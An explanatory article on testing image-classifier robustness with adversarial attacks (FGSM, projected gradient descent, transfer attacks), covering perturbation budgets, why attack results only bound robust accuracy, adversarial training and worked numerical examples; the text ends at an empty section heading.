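# Gradient attacks and transfer attacks as tests of classifier robustness

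## What does attacking a classifier tell us about its robustness?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as labeling a photograph "cat" or a loan application "likely to default". Adversarial robustness is its ability to keep giving the right answer when someone deliberately makes small changes to its inputs. Researchers mostly measure this by attacking the classifier. They search around each test input for a small change that causes an error, then count the inputs for which the search fails. An input changed within a set limit so that the classifier gets it wrong is called an adversarial example. Much of the published evidence comes from a few attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step in a direction that raises the model's error, projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, and a transfer attack builds inputs using a different model,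 then tries them on the one under test.

Spammers had long been evading filters, and academics had already studied how to evade simple linear classifiers, when the modern subject began in 2013. That year, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) attacked detectors of malicious PDF files in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*. They modified a malicious file by following the gradient of the detector's score downhill until the file passed as harmless, while keeping it within a maximum distance of the original. They also tested an attacker who has no access to the detector's internals and must train a substitute for it. In December, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it to a wrong category they had chosen.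 For every network and image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see.

### The loss and the input gradient

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. Most of the results come from three image collections. MNIST contains greyscale scans of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains tiny colour photographs in ten categories. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. ImageNet contains larger photographs, and its usual version has a thousand categories.

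The model turns the list into a probability for each category and returns the most likely one. Its loss is a number that grows as the answer gets worse. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label, so it is 0.01 if that probability was 99% and 4.6 if it was 1%. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise it.

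An attacker can decide how to change an image using the input gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value rises. If the entry for some pixel is 3, brightening the pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.03, and darkening it by the same amount lowers the loss by about as much. Backpropagation, the routine that computes gradients for training, also computes this one, so finding it takes little computation. However, the gradient predicts the loss accurately only for small changes to the current image, and in some models it is badly misleading.

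### How much change to allow

If an attacker could change an image without limit, they could replace a cat with a dog, and the attack would not test robustness. Researchers therefore limit changes to a perturbation budget, written ε, chosen so that the correct label should stay the same for every change within it.

Pixel values here are on a scale from 0 to 1. Ordinary image files store 256 levels, so neighbouring levels are 1/255 apart, about 0.004. With a budget of 8/255, about 0.031, an attacker can move a pixel value by up to eight levels either way. A pixel at 0.500 can end up anywhere from 0.469 to 0.531. One at 0.010 can rise to 0.041 but can fall only to 0, because the result must be a valid image.

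That describes a budget in the ℓ∞ norm, which measures a change by the largest change to any one number, so every pixel can move by the full 8/255 at once. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Moving all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, far over the customary ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Spread evenly, a budget of 0.5 allows a change of only about 2.3/255 per number, but the attacker could also use all of it to shift a single colour value by half the scale, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids.

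The customary perturbation sizes are 8/255 (ℓ∞) or 0.5 (ℓ2) for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 (ℓ∞) for ImageNet. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind a public leaderboard that re-tests published models under a common protocol, uses these sizes. Perturbations can be much larger on MNIST. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used 0.25, on the grounds that each pixel amounts to "ink" or "no ink" and people read the altered digits without trouble.

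Real attackers don't have to stay within an ℓ∞ limit. A malware author, for example, needs the program to still run, and a limit on pixel changes has no obvious equivalent for programs. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) still defends testing with such limits, because a model that cannot withstand small ℓ∞ or ℓ2 changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks. The paper does not claim that withstanding these changes makes a model safe against realistic attacks.

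### Robustness as a worst case

With a budget in place, the definition is short. For an input x with correct label y, and a model f, find

max L(f(x + δ), y) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where L is the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, average this maximum over the data and take the result as the measure of robustness. They then read the known attacks as different attempts at solving the maximisation, FGSM crudely and PGD more thoroughly. The version that people quote is robust accuracy. The true robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model labels correctly at every point of the allowed region, the original included.

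Robustness depends on how a classifier handles every allowed change to an input, and testing random changes reveals little about the worst one. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to MNIST digits that they were hardly readable, and the classifier still labeled about half of them correctly. Adversarial changes around one-sixteenth of that size brought accuracy to zero. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

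### What a failed attack proves

If an attack finds an altered image within the budget that the model mislabels, the model is not robust on the original image at that budget. Anyone can verify this by measuring the change and running the model, regardless of how the attacker found the altered image.

If an attack finds no adversarial example, either none exists or the search missed one, and the failure looks the same in both cases. Checking every possible image is infeasible. Each number in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels within 8/255, which makes roughly 10 to the power 3,780 candidate images around one photograph. A fast method that always works is also unlikely to exist, since, as Croce and colleagues note, the exact calculation is NP-hard (in the class of problems with no known fast general method) even for networks with a single layer.

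An attack can overestimate a classifier's robustness but not underestimate it, because the worst loss in the region is at least as high as the loss at any point the attack reaches. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) describes the loss an attack finds as a lower bound on the true risk. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, so a model that scores 60% under some attack has a robust accuracy of 60% or less. A stronger attack can only bring this bound closer to the true value, as *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) explains.

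So when several attacks give different robust accuracies, the lowest is the best estimate, and averaging them makes no sense. Counting only the images that survive every attack gives a better estimate still. If attack A breaks images 1 to 30 out of a hundred and attack B breaks images 21 to 50, each alone gives a robust accuracy of 70%, but only 50 images survive both, so the estimate should be 50%. Carlini and colleagues recommend this per-image count. The RobustBench leaderboard takes a similar approach. Its standard test, AutoAttack, runs a fixed set of four attacks in sequence, each on the images that survived the earlier ones, and the leaderboard also shows any lower figure that someone reports.

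Re-tests of published defences support this argument. Uesato and colleagues re-tested an ImageNet defence that scored 75%, at a budget of 2/255, against the kind of attack its inventors had used, and found that it scored 0% under a stronger attack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, re-tested more than 50 published models and measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported for all but one, often by more than ten percentage points.

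A failed attack doesn't prove that a classifier is robust, but it is some evidence of robustness, and the harder people tried, the stronger that evidence is. Carlini and colleagues argue that we should trust a defence only after its inventors have made a serious effort to break it, with attacks designed for that defence, and have failed.

Certified methods, by contrast, prove that no adversarial example exists for a given input, and so give a lower bound on robust accuracy that holds against any future attack. This bound is often very pessimistic, especially for networks that were not trained for certification.

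In a few small cases, robust accuracy can be computed exactly, which shows how far off both bounds were. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, wrote a network and its allowed region as a system of linear constraints with some yes-or-no variables. A solver then either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists. For one MNIST network with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, PGD put robust accuracy at 60.8% and the best earlier certificate guaranteed 37.5%, while the true figure was 51.0%. For a network of the same design at a budget of 0.1, PGD gave 95.9%, the certificate guaranteed 94.2%, and the true figure was 95.6%. PGD therefore overestimated robust accuracy by 9.8 points in the first case and 0.3 points in the second, and only the exact calculation could show this.

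### Two ways of counting

Papers report attacks either as robust accuracy, the share of all test inputs that the model still gets right under attack, or as attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs that it gets wrong. The two don't always add up to 100%, because they may be computed over different sets of inputs. Suppose a model correctly labels 900 of 1,000 test images, and an attack makes it mislabel 450 of those 900. Robust accuracy is 45%. The success rate is 50% if the tester attacked only the 900 images, but it can be 55% if the tester attacked all 1,000 and counted every wrong answer, including the 100 that were wrong before the attack.

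Researchers differ on whether an attack's success rate should include images the model already mislabeled before they were altered. Doldo and colleagues hold that an adversarial example is meaningful only if the model classified the original correctly. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a large benchmark of transfer attacks, counts every altered image that the target model mislabels, whether or not it labeled the original correctly. The difference between the two rates is small for an accurate model but can be large for a poor one, so readers need to know which method was used to interpret a success rate.

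### What the attacker can get at

In security research, a threat model is the set of assumptions made about an attacker. Carlini and colleagues divide it into goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). The budget defines the attacker's capabilities by limiting how much they can change the input. FGSM and PGD assume the attacker knows the classifier's gradients, while the transfer attack does not.

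An attacker with white-box access has full access to the model, including its gradients. FGSM needs this because it uses the target's input gradient once per image, and PGD uses it at every step. Anything less is black-box access, which covers two situations. In the first, the attacker can send inputs to the model, read its outputs (either probabilities or just the final label), and use trial and error to find a direction in which to change the input. In the second, the attacker cannot query the target before submitting the finished inputs. Transfer attacks are designed for this second situation and take gradients from a substitute model instead. In practice these cases can overlap, since an attacker who can query the target may use its answers to train the substitute, as Biggio and colleagues proposed. The taxonomy of the US standards agency, NIST (2025), has separate headings for white-box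 evasion, black-box evasion and transferability.

White-box tests give the attacker the classifier's gradients, which real attackers often lack. Carlini and colleagues defend this with Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography: assume that the enemy knows the system, because secrets about a design leak. White-box robustness also implies black-box robustness, but not the reverse, because an attacker with full access can do everything that an attacker without it can do. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) sets a minimum for any convincing threat model, in which the attacker knows the architecture and the training algorithm and can query the model. By that standard, a transfer attack that never queries the defended model is a weak test of a defence, even if it resembles real attacks.

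### Training against the attack

Attacks can also be used in training to make a classifier more robust. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model during training, trains it to label the resulting adversarial examples correctly, then attacks the updated model, repeating this until training ends. Mądry and colleagues formulate this as choosing the weights that minimize the worst-case loss. Szegedy and colleagues tried a version in 2013, but their search for adversarial examples was slow. Goodfellow and colleagues made it fast with FGSM, and on MNIST one network's error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Since the test used the same attack as the training, that result probably overstates the model's robustness.

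In 2020, Croce and Hein counted adversarial training among the few defences that nobody had broken, but it lowers accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 184 adversarially trained models from RobustBench with standard models of the same or similar design. On average, the adversarially trained models were 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images, depending on the dataset and perturbation budget. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's data, at a budget of 8/255, labels 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.28% under AutoAttack. Of the roughly 25% it gets wrong under attack, 6.4 points are images it mislabels even without an attack. The 75.28% is an upper bound on the model's robust accuracy, as is any accuracy measured this way, because a stronger attack could find more errors.

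## How does the fast gradient sign method work?

FGSM computes the input gradient once, then moves every pixel by the full budget ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. Goodfellow and colleagues published it in 2014 as

x′ = x + ε · sign(g),

where x is the original image, g is the input gradient of the loss at x, and sign(g) replaces each entry of g with +1, −1 or 0. A pixel whose gradient entry is 3 moves by ε, and so does a pixel whose entry is 0.01. Some of the new values may fall below 0 or rise above 1. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016), in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, describe standard code for the attack that can also clip such values back into the valid range.

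The fast gradient sign method computes how strongly each pixel affects the loss, then keeps only the sign of each effect. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the sign is all an attacker needs, as long as the loss is approximately linear across the allowed region.

### The best step on a linear function

For a small change δ, the loss is approximately

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

The attacker wants the largest possible sum, with each δ between −ε and ε. Because this limit applies to each pixel separately, the attacker can choose the best value for each one: ε if its gradient entry is positive, −ε if it is negative. Each pixel then raises the loss by ε times the absolute value of its entry, so the total rise is ε times the sum of those absolute values, which is the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. If the gradient is (3, −0.5, 0.01) and ε is 0.03, the best change is (0.03, −0.03, 0.03), and the loss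 rises by 0.03 × 3.51, or about 0.105. The third pixel contributes almost nothing, but changing it doesn't limit how much the other pixels can change.

Under an ℓ2 budget, changing one pixel leaves less of the budget for the others. The best step follows the gradient, scaled to length ε, so in this example nearly all of the change goes to the first pixel. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) show that, in general and to a first approximation, the best attack raises the loss by ε times the "dual norm" of the gradient. This is the ℓ1 norm for an ℓ∞ budget and the ℓ2 norm for an ℓ2 budget.

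For logistic regression with two classes, FGSM finds the worst allowed change exactly. The model computes a score s = w·x + b, a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, and picks the class from the sign of s. With the correct label y written as +1 or −1, the loss is log(1 + exp(−y·s)), so an attacker raises the loss by lowering y·s. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels is −y·p·w, where p is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. Since p is always positive, the signs of the gradient are the same everywhere in the allowed region, and a second step could not improve on the first. FGSM lowers y·s by ε times the ℓ1 norm of w, which is the most any allowed change can lower it.

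For a linear model with two classes, accuracy under FGSM equals true robust accuracy, whereas for most models it is only an upper bound. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on the original images and 99% after FGSM with ε = 0.25, so its robust accuracy at that budget was 1%. A ten-class model has ten sets of weights, and usually no single change to the image works perfectly against all of them, so FGSM only approximates the strongest attack, even if the model has no hidden layers.

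### Why dimension matters

Suppose a linear classifier has 100 input features, each with a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, and labels an input correctly with a margin of 0.5, so the label changes only if the score falls by more than 0.5. With ε = 0.06, FGSM moves each feature by 0.06 in the direction opposite to its weight's sign, which lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.06 = 0.006. Together, the 100 changes lower the score by 0.6, so the label changes.

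If every feature instead moves by the same 0.06 in a direction chosen by coin toss, some changes raise the score, others lower it, and they mostly cancel. The typical net movement (one standard deviation) is √100 × 0.006 = 0.06, a tenth of what FGSM achieves. Flipping the label would require at least 92 of the 100 changes to go the right way, which has about a one in six billion billion chance of happening.

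The gap widens as the number of features, n, grows, because changes that all push the score the same way add up in proportion to n, while random changes add up in proportion to √n. If all the weights are the same size, the signed step moves the score √n times as far as a typical random step. That is 28 times as far for an MNIST digit, about 55 times for a CIFAR-10 photograph, and about 518 times for an ImageNet photograph of 299 by 299 pixels, which has 268,203 features.

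Training with random noise is also a poor defence, for the same reason. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on MNIST digits with added random noise of the same maximum size as the attack. FGSM still caused error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

Goodfellow and colleagues expected FGSM's effect on the score to grow in proportion to n. In the example, going from 100 features to 10,000 with the same weights would raise the effect from 0.6 to 60. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues pointed out that the weights don't stay the same, because developers normally set a unit's initial weights in proportion to 1/√n to keep signals a steady size as they pass through the network. With 10,000 features, the weights would be around 0.01. FGSM would then move the score by 6, while random changes would still move it by about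 0.06. FGSM's effect therefore grows in proportion to √n.

They proved this for a broad class of networks at the start of training, then checked whether it still held after training. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained a similar network at each size. In the trained networks, the ℓ1 norm of the gradient and the vulnerability both grew in proportion to √n, while accuracy on unaltered images stayed the same. Copying pixels adds no information, so the extra vulnerability must come from the networks, not the images. Adversarial training reduced the effect, and enough of it removed the effect.

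### What FGSM did to early networks

Although FGSM is a simple attack, it caused high error rates in the 2014 experiments. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, it raised the error rate of a softmax classifier (logistic regression extended to ten classes) to 99.9% and that of a maxout network (a deep network whose units each output the largest of several linear functions) to 89.4%. The maxout network gave its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.1, a convolutional maxout network (one that scans the image with small filters) had an error rate of 87.15% and gave its wrong answers an average probability of 96.6%.

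That CIFAR-10 budget of 0.1 is hard to compare with the customary 8/255 because Goodfellow and colleagues had preprocessed the images to give their values a standard deviation of roughly 0.5. The budget is therefore about a fifth of a standard deviation, not a tenth of the raw pixel scale. The MNIST budget does use the raw scale and is large, at about 64 of the 255 levels.

Three years later, Mądry and colleagues trained a better MNIST network with two convolutional layers. It labelled 99.2% of the test digits correctly, but only 6.4% after FGSM with ε = 0.3. These results don't show how well FGSM tests a defended model, because neither this network nor the 2014 ones had been trained to resist attack.

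Larger photographs need far smaller changes. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the label that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, gave to one photograph by shifting each value by about one level. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) took 1,000 photographs that another ImageNet classifier, Inception v3, had labelled correctly and searched for the smallest ε at which FGSM caused any error on each. FGSM succeeded on every photograph, with an average smallest ε of 0.004, again about one level. Their own ℓ∞ attack, which is much slower, needed changes of the same average size, to the precision they reported.

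### One gradient, and how far it reaches

FGSM needs one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient, about as much work as processing one image in training. MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, so attacking the entire test set takes about a sixth of the work of one run through the training data, plus a forward pass per altered image to get its new label. By contrast, when Carlini and Wagner compared ways to formulate their own attacks, they ran 20 rounds of 10,000 gradient steps, or 200,000 gradients per image. They write that FGSM was designed to be fast, not to find the smallest possible change.

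FGSM is fast because it measures the slope of the loss at only one point and then jumps to the edge of the allowed region, but this means it can overshoot. If the loss rises along the FGSM direction until each pixel has moved by 0.02 and then falls, FGSM with ε = 0.02 lands on the peak and may cause an error. With ε = 0.03 it jumps past the peak and may fail, even though the larger ε allows every change that the smaller one did. Accuracy under FGSM can therefore rise as ε increases, although true robust accuracy never can. A tester can partly fix this by trying several shorter steps in the same direction, each of which takes only a forward pass.

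How small ε must be for the straight-line prediction to work depends on the network. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that first-order effects accounted for most of the vulnerability they measured on CIFAR-10, but they mainly tested changes of 0.5% of the pixel range, about a sixth of the customary 8/255. Mądry and colleagues found that when ε is small, the loss is often linear enough for FGSM to land close to where a multi-step attack would. As ε grew, the damaging changes they found lined up less with the gradient at the original image, and some pointed partly against it.

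Mądry and colleagues also describe a defence whose inventors reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 after testing it only against FGSM. An attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same grey square, so no classifier can tell the categories apart. On a test set with ten equally common categories, the defence's true accuracy could not have been above 10%.

FGSM also does badly in targeted attacks, where the attacker computes the loss for the desired label and steps to lower it. Carlini and Wagner chose wrong labels at random as targets and let FGSM use any ε, however large, counting a success if any ε produced the chosen label. It succeeded on 42% of MNIST images, 51% of CIFAR-10 images and 2% of ImageNet images. An iterative version, which takes many small gradient-sign steps, succeeded on 100%, 100% and 99%. On ImageNet, a single step could push a photograph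 out of its category but almost never into a chosen one. With a thousand categories, the starting gradient may point roughly toward the chosen label, but other wrong labels can score higher along the way, and FGSM cannot change direction because it takes only one step.

### Does linearity cause adversarial examples?

Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of FGSM as evidence that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Earlier explanations had attributed the vulnerability to the networks' extreme nonlinearity. Developers choose components that behave almost linearly because they make networks easier to train, but a nearly linear function of thousands of inputs is vulnerable to the attack in the worked example.

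"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" gives some direct evidence for its linear explanation of these attacks. It plots a maxout network's scores for the ten digits as one image moves along its FGSM direction. The scores changed in conspicuously straight segments, and the network kept giving the wrong label over a wide range of ε. The paper also tests an RBF network, a strongly nonlinear model that gives confident answers only near patterns it has learned. FGSM raised its error rate on MNIST to 55.4%, but its average confidence in its mistakes was only 1.2%. Later, Carlini and Wagner drew a straight line from each of 1,000 test images to an adversarial example, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The score for the target label changed almost linearly along the line, with a correlation above 0.9.

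Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the theory more strictly. Many networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. These networks are exactly linear within each of a huge number of small regions of input space, and their slope changes at the boundaries between regions. They wrote an algorithm that finds every boundary along a line between two images. If the theory were literally true, an image and its FGSM version would lie in the same region. Instead, the line between them crossed many regions, and for normally trained networks it usually crossed more than a line of the same length in a random direction.

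They recognised that this might be too strict, since a path could cross many boundaries and barely bend at any of them. So they also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradient in each region along the path. The two differed by more than 250% on average, so they concluded that the starting gradient is a poor guide to the rest of the path.

The 250% figure is weaker evidence than the count of regions. The difference between two gradients depends on length as well as direction, so a gradient that kept its direction and grew to three and a half times its length would also differ by 250%. FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient's entries, so a change in length alone doesn't affect it. In logistic regression, the gradient of the loss is about 500 times longer where the model gives the correct answer a probability of 50% than where it gives 99.9%, yet its signs never change and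 FGSM is exact. The result is also compatible with Carlini and Wagner's nearly straight lines, because the slope along one line can stay fairly steady while many of the gradient's thousands of entries change.

The theory that too much linearity causes adversarial examples has more trouble explaining robust networks, which it predicts should be less linear than normally trained ones. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that they were more linear. For the same change in input, they counted up to five times fewer linear regions in networks trained to resist attack than in normally trained ones.

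Simon-Gabriel and colleagues offer a better account, at least for small changes. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with several methods at several strengths and found that a network's vulnerability followed the average size of its gradients almost exactly, regardless of the method. On this account, networks are vulnerable because their slopes are steep. A perfectly linear function can still be safe if its slope is gentle, which would explain how robust networks can be both more linear and harder to attack. Goodfellow and colleagues were right that many tiny changes can add up to a large one when the slope is steep across many inputs, but this can happen even if the network isn't linear all the way to the adversarial example.

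### Why people still use it

FGSM was still the main or only gradient attack in some applied work in 2025 and 2026. *Graph Neural Network Learning on the Pediatric Structural Connectome* (2025) used it to test all its deep-learning models, which classify maps of the connections in children's brains. *AI-Enhanced Resilience in Power Systems* (2025) chose it for its simplicity and speed to simulate cyberattacks on a model that predicts whether a power grid's voltage will stay stable. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026) describes a proposed audit of clinical models in which FGSM makes up 35% of the security score, and also cites how little computation the attack needs.

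Besides taking less computing time, FGSM is easier to set up than a multi-step attack. Its only setting is ε, while a multi-step attack also needs a step size and a number of steps, and a careless choice of either can make the attack weaker than it should be. A short formula that is hard to get wrong appeals to researchers whose main subject is brains or power grids.

A high error rate under FGSM shows that a classifier is vulnerable, but a low one is weak evidence that it is robust, especially if the developers trained it on FGSM examples, which can teach it to resist FGSM and little else. Mądry and colleagues call evaluations that use only FGSM not fully reliable. Some recent applied studies therefore also run a stronger attack. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) reports FGSM at several budgets alongside PGD, which it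 describes as the gold standard for most researchers. *Evasion Attacks* (2026), a deliberately small study that students can reproduce, also includes both.

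## How does projected gradient descent work, and how close does it come to the worst case?

FGSM measures the slope of the loss once. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and measures the slope again before each one. If a step leaves the allowed region, the attack moves the input to the nearest allowed point, which is the "projection" in the name. Despite the word "descent", the method is really gradient ascent because the attacker is trying to increase the loss, as Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) point out in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*.

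Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, trace PGD back to the 2016 basic iterative method (BIM, also called I-FGSM), which repeats small FGSM steps. BIM starts from the original image, while PGD usually starts from a random point near it.

### The algorithm

The attacker chooses a budget ε, a step size α, a number of steps and a number of restarts. For an ℓ∞ budget, the attack on one image x runs as follows.

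1. Choose a random starting change δ, drawing each entry evenly from between −ε and ε, and clip it so that x + δ is a valid image.
2. Compute the input gradient g at x + δ, the current point.
3. Take a signed step by replacing δ with δ + α · sign(g).
4. Project. Any entry of δ above ε becomes ε, and any entry below −ε becomes −ε.
5. Clip to valid inputs. Any pixel of x + δ below 0 becomes 0, and any pixel above 1 becomes 1.
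6. Run the model on x + δ. If the label is wrong, the attack has succeeded and can stop. Otherwise go back to line 2, until the steps run out.
7. Go back to line 1 and try again from a new random point, until the restarts run out.
8. Keep the worst result. The image counts as robust only if it survived every step of every restart.

The check in line 6 is easy to leave out. Doldo and colleagues found that three popular attack libraries don't check for success during a run and always complete every step. This wastes time, and a program that checks only the last point can also miss an adversarial example it reached at an earlier step.

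Under an ℓ2 budget, lines 3 and 4 change. The step usually follows the gradient itself, scaled to length α. If δ is longer than ε, the projection multiplies every entry by ε divided by the length of δ. With ε = 0.5, a change of (0.6, 0.8) has length 1, so it becomes (0.3, 0.4). Clipping to valid pixel values afterwards keeps the change within the budget, because the original pixels were already valid and clipping can only move a pixel closer to its original value.

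### A worked example

Suppose a classifier has two input features, and changing them by δ₁ and δ₂ gives the loss

L = δ₁ − 2.5·δ₁² + 0.1·δ₂.

Suppose also that the classifier errs whenever L is above 0.125, and that ε is 0.3. The gradient is (1 − 5δ₁, 0.1), which equals (1, 0.1) at the original input. Both signs are positive, so FGSM moves to (0.3, 0.3), where the loss is 0.3 − 0.225 + 0.03 = 0.105. This is below 0.125, so the attack fails, and a tester who used only FGSM would count this input as robust.

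PGD with a step size of 0.1, starting from zero to keep the arithmetic simple, goes like this:

| Step | Gradient before the step | δ after the step | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.085 |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.120 |
| 3 | (0, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.3) | 0.130 |
| 4 | (0, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.4), projected to (0.2, 0.3) | 0.130 |

By the third step the slope in the first feature is zero, so that feature stays at 0.2 while the second keeps moving. The loss reaches 0.13 and the classifier misclassifies the input. A fourth step would push the second feature to 0.4, and the projection would bring it back to 0.3. No allowed change gives a higher loss than (0.2, 0.3), so PGD has found the exact worst case.

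The earlier run succeeded partly by luck. Starting from (0.05, 0) with the same step size, the first feature moves to 0.15, then alternates between 0.25 and 0.15, jumping over the peak at 0.2 each time. The loss never gets above 0.124, so this run fails on an input that does have an adversarial example. With half the step size, the attack succeeds on the sixth step. A new random start would probably work too, since about 89% of random starts succeed here with a step size of 0.1 and enough steps. Trying two random starts instead of one cuts the chance of failure from about 11% to about 1%.

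### One half of a min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues describe training a robust classifier as a single problem with two halves:

minimise over the weights θ the average, over images x with labels y, of max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all allowed δ.

The attacker works on the inner maximum, and the developer works on the outer minimum. If the developer could make the worst-case loss on an image small enough, no attack could fool the network with an allowed change to that image.

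The guarantee depends on solving the inner half, which PGD only approximates. For training, this matters less than one might expect. Danskin's theorem implies that a developer can compute the gradient for the weights at the worst-case image, as if that image were fixed, and use it to reduce the worst-case loss. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact worst case. PGD on a ReLU network meets neither condition, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily during training. Wong and colleagues argue that developers can train against quite a rough attack, though they still recommend many steps and restarts for testing.

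### What 100,000 restarts measured

The inner problem looks hard because the loss can have many separate peaks inside the allowed region, and an attack that only climbs may stop on a low one. Earlier researchers had concluded it was intractable and used the linear approximation behind FGSM instead. Mądry and colleagues examined the peaks directly.

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" ran PGD on five test images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10, starting from 100,000 random points per image and continuing until the loss stopped rising. It tested both normally and adversarially trained networks. For each image and network, the final losses were tightly grouped, with no outliers. In separate plots of 20 runs per image, the loss rose quickly and levelled off after a small number of steps.

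The runs reached different peaks of the loss. Their end points were about as far apart as random points in the allowed region, in directions nearly at right angles to each other. Along a straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. The region therefore contains many peaks of similar height, so the final loss depends little on which one a run reaches.

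These measurements cover ten images. The conjecture is that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss will find much higher peaks than PGD does, and that a network robust to PGD is therefore robust to all such attacks. This is why they call PGD a "universal" first-order adversary, where "first-order" means that the attack uses gradients but not curvature. As further evidence, they report that networks trained against PGD also withstood the other attacks they tried.

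"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" acknowledges that isolated, much higher peaks in the loss could exist, and random restarts are a poor way to rule them out. Suppose PGD reaches such a peak only from inside a box covering 98% of the allowed range of every pixel. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a uniformly random start lands in that box with probability 0.98^784, or about one in 7.6 million. A hundred thousand random starts would most likely all miss it.

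Points with similar losses can also get different labels. In the worked example, the run that failed ended at a loss of 0.124, and the worst case was 0.13. These would look the same on a histogram of losses, but the classifier errs only at the worst case. This may be why restarts can cause errors on more images even where the final losses are tightly grouped.

### How much extra effort finds

The same group then trained an MNIST network against PGD with ε = 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01, and attacked it with increasing effort:

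| Attack | Gradients per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 2,000 | 89.3% |

The network got 1.2% of the images wrong without any attack. FGSM raised that to 4.4%, and the strongest PGD attack raised it to 10.7%, so PGD caused about three times as many new errors as FGSM. The CIFAR-10 network was much weaker, with 45.8% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD. Accuracy was still falling at the bottom of the table, which suggests that a stronger attack could push it below 89.3%.

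A second MNIST network suggests how close PGD may come to the worst case. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *mnist challenge*, published a network trained in the same way and kept a public list of attacks on it until 2022. Its accuracy was 96.36% under FGSM, 92.52% under 100 steps of PGD, and 89.62% with 50 restarts added. The best attack submitted, in August 2021, lowered accuracy to 88.00%. After almost four years of competition, that was 1.62 points below the original PGD result with restarts, a difference of 162 images out of 10,000.

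Better-run PGD could have found most of those images. Gowal and colleagues kept the 100 steps and 50 restarts and changed only the other settings, which gave 89.03%. With 1,000 steps and 1,800 restarts, they reached 88.21%. This took up to 1.8 million gradients per image, 360 times the computation, and lowered accuracy by another 0.82 points. For this network, the conjecture looks about right, since PGD came within about 0.2 points of the best known attack of any kind, but only with far more computation than most testers would use.

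### Step size and number of steps

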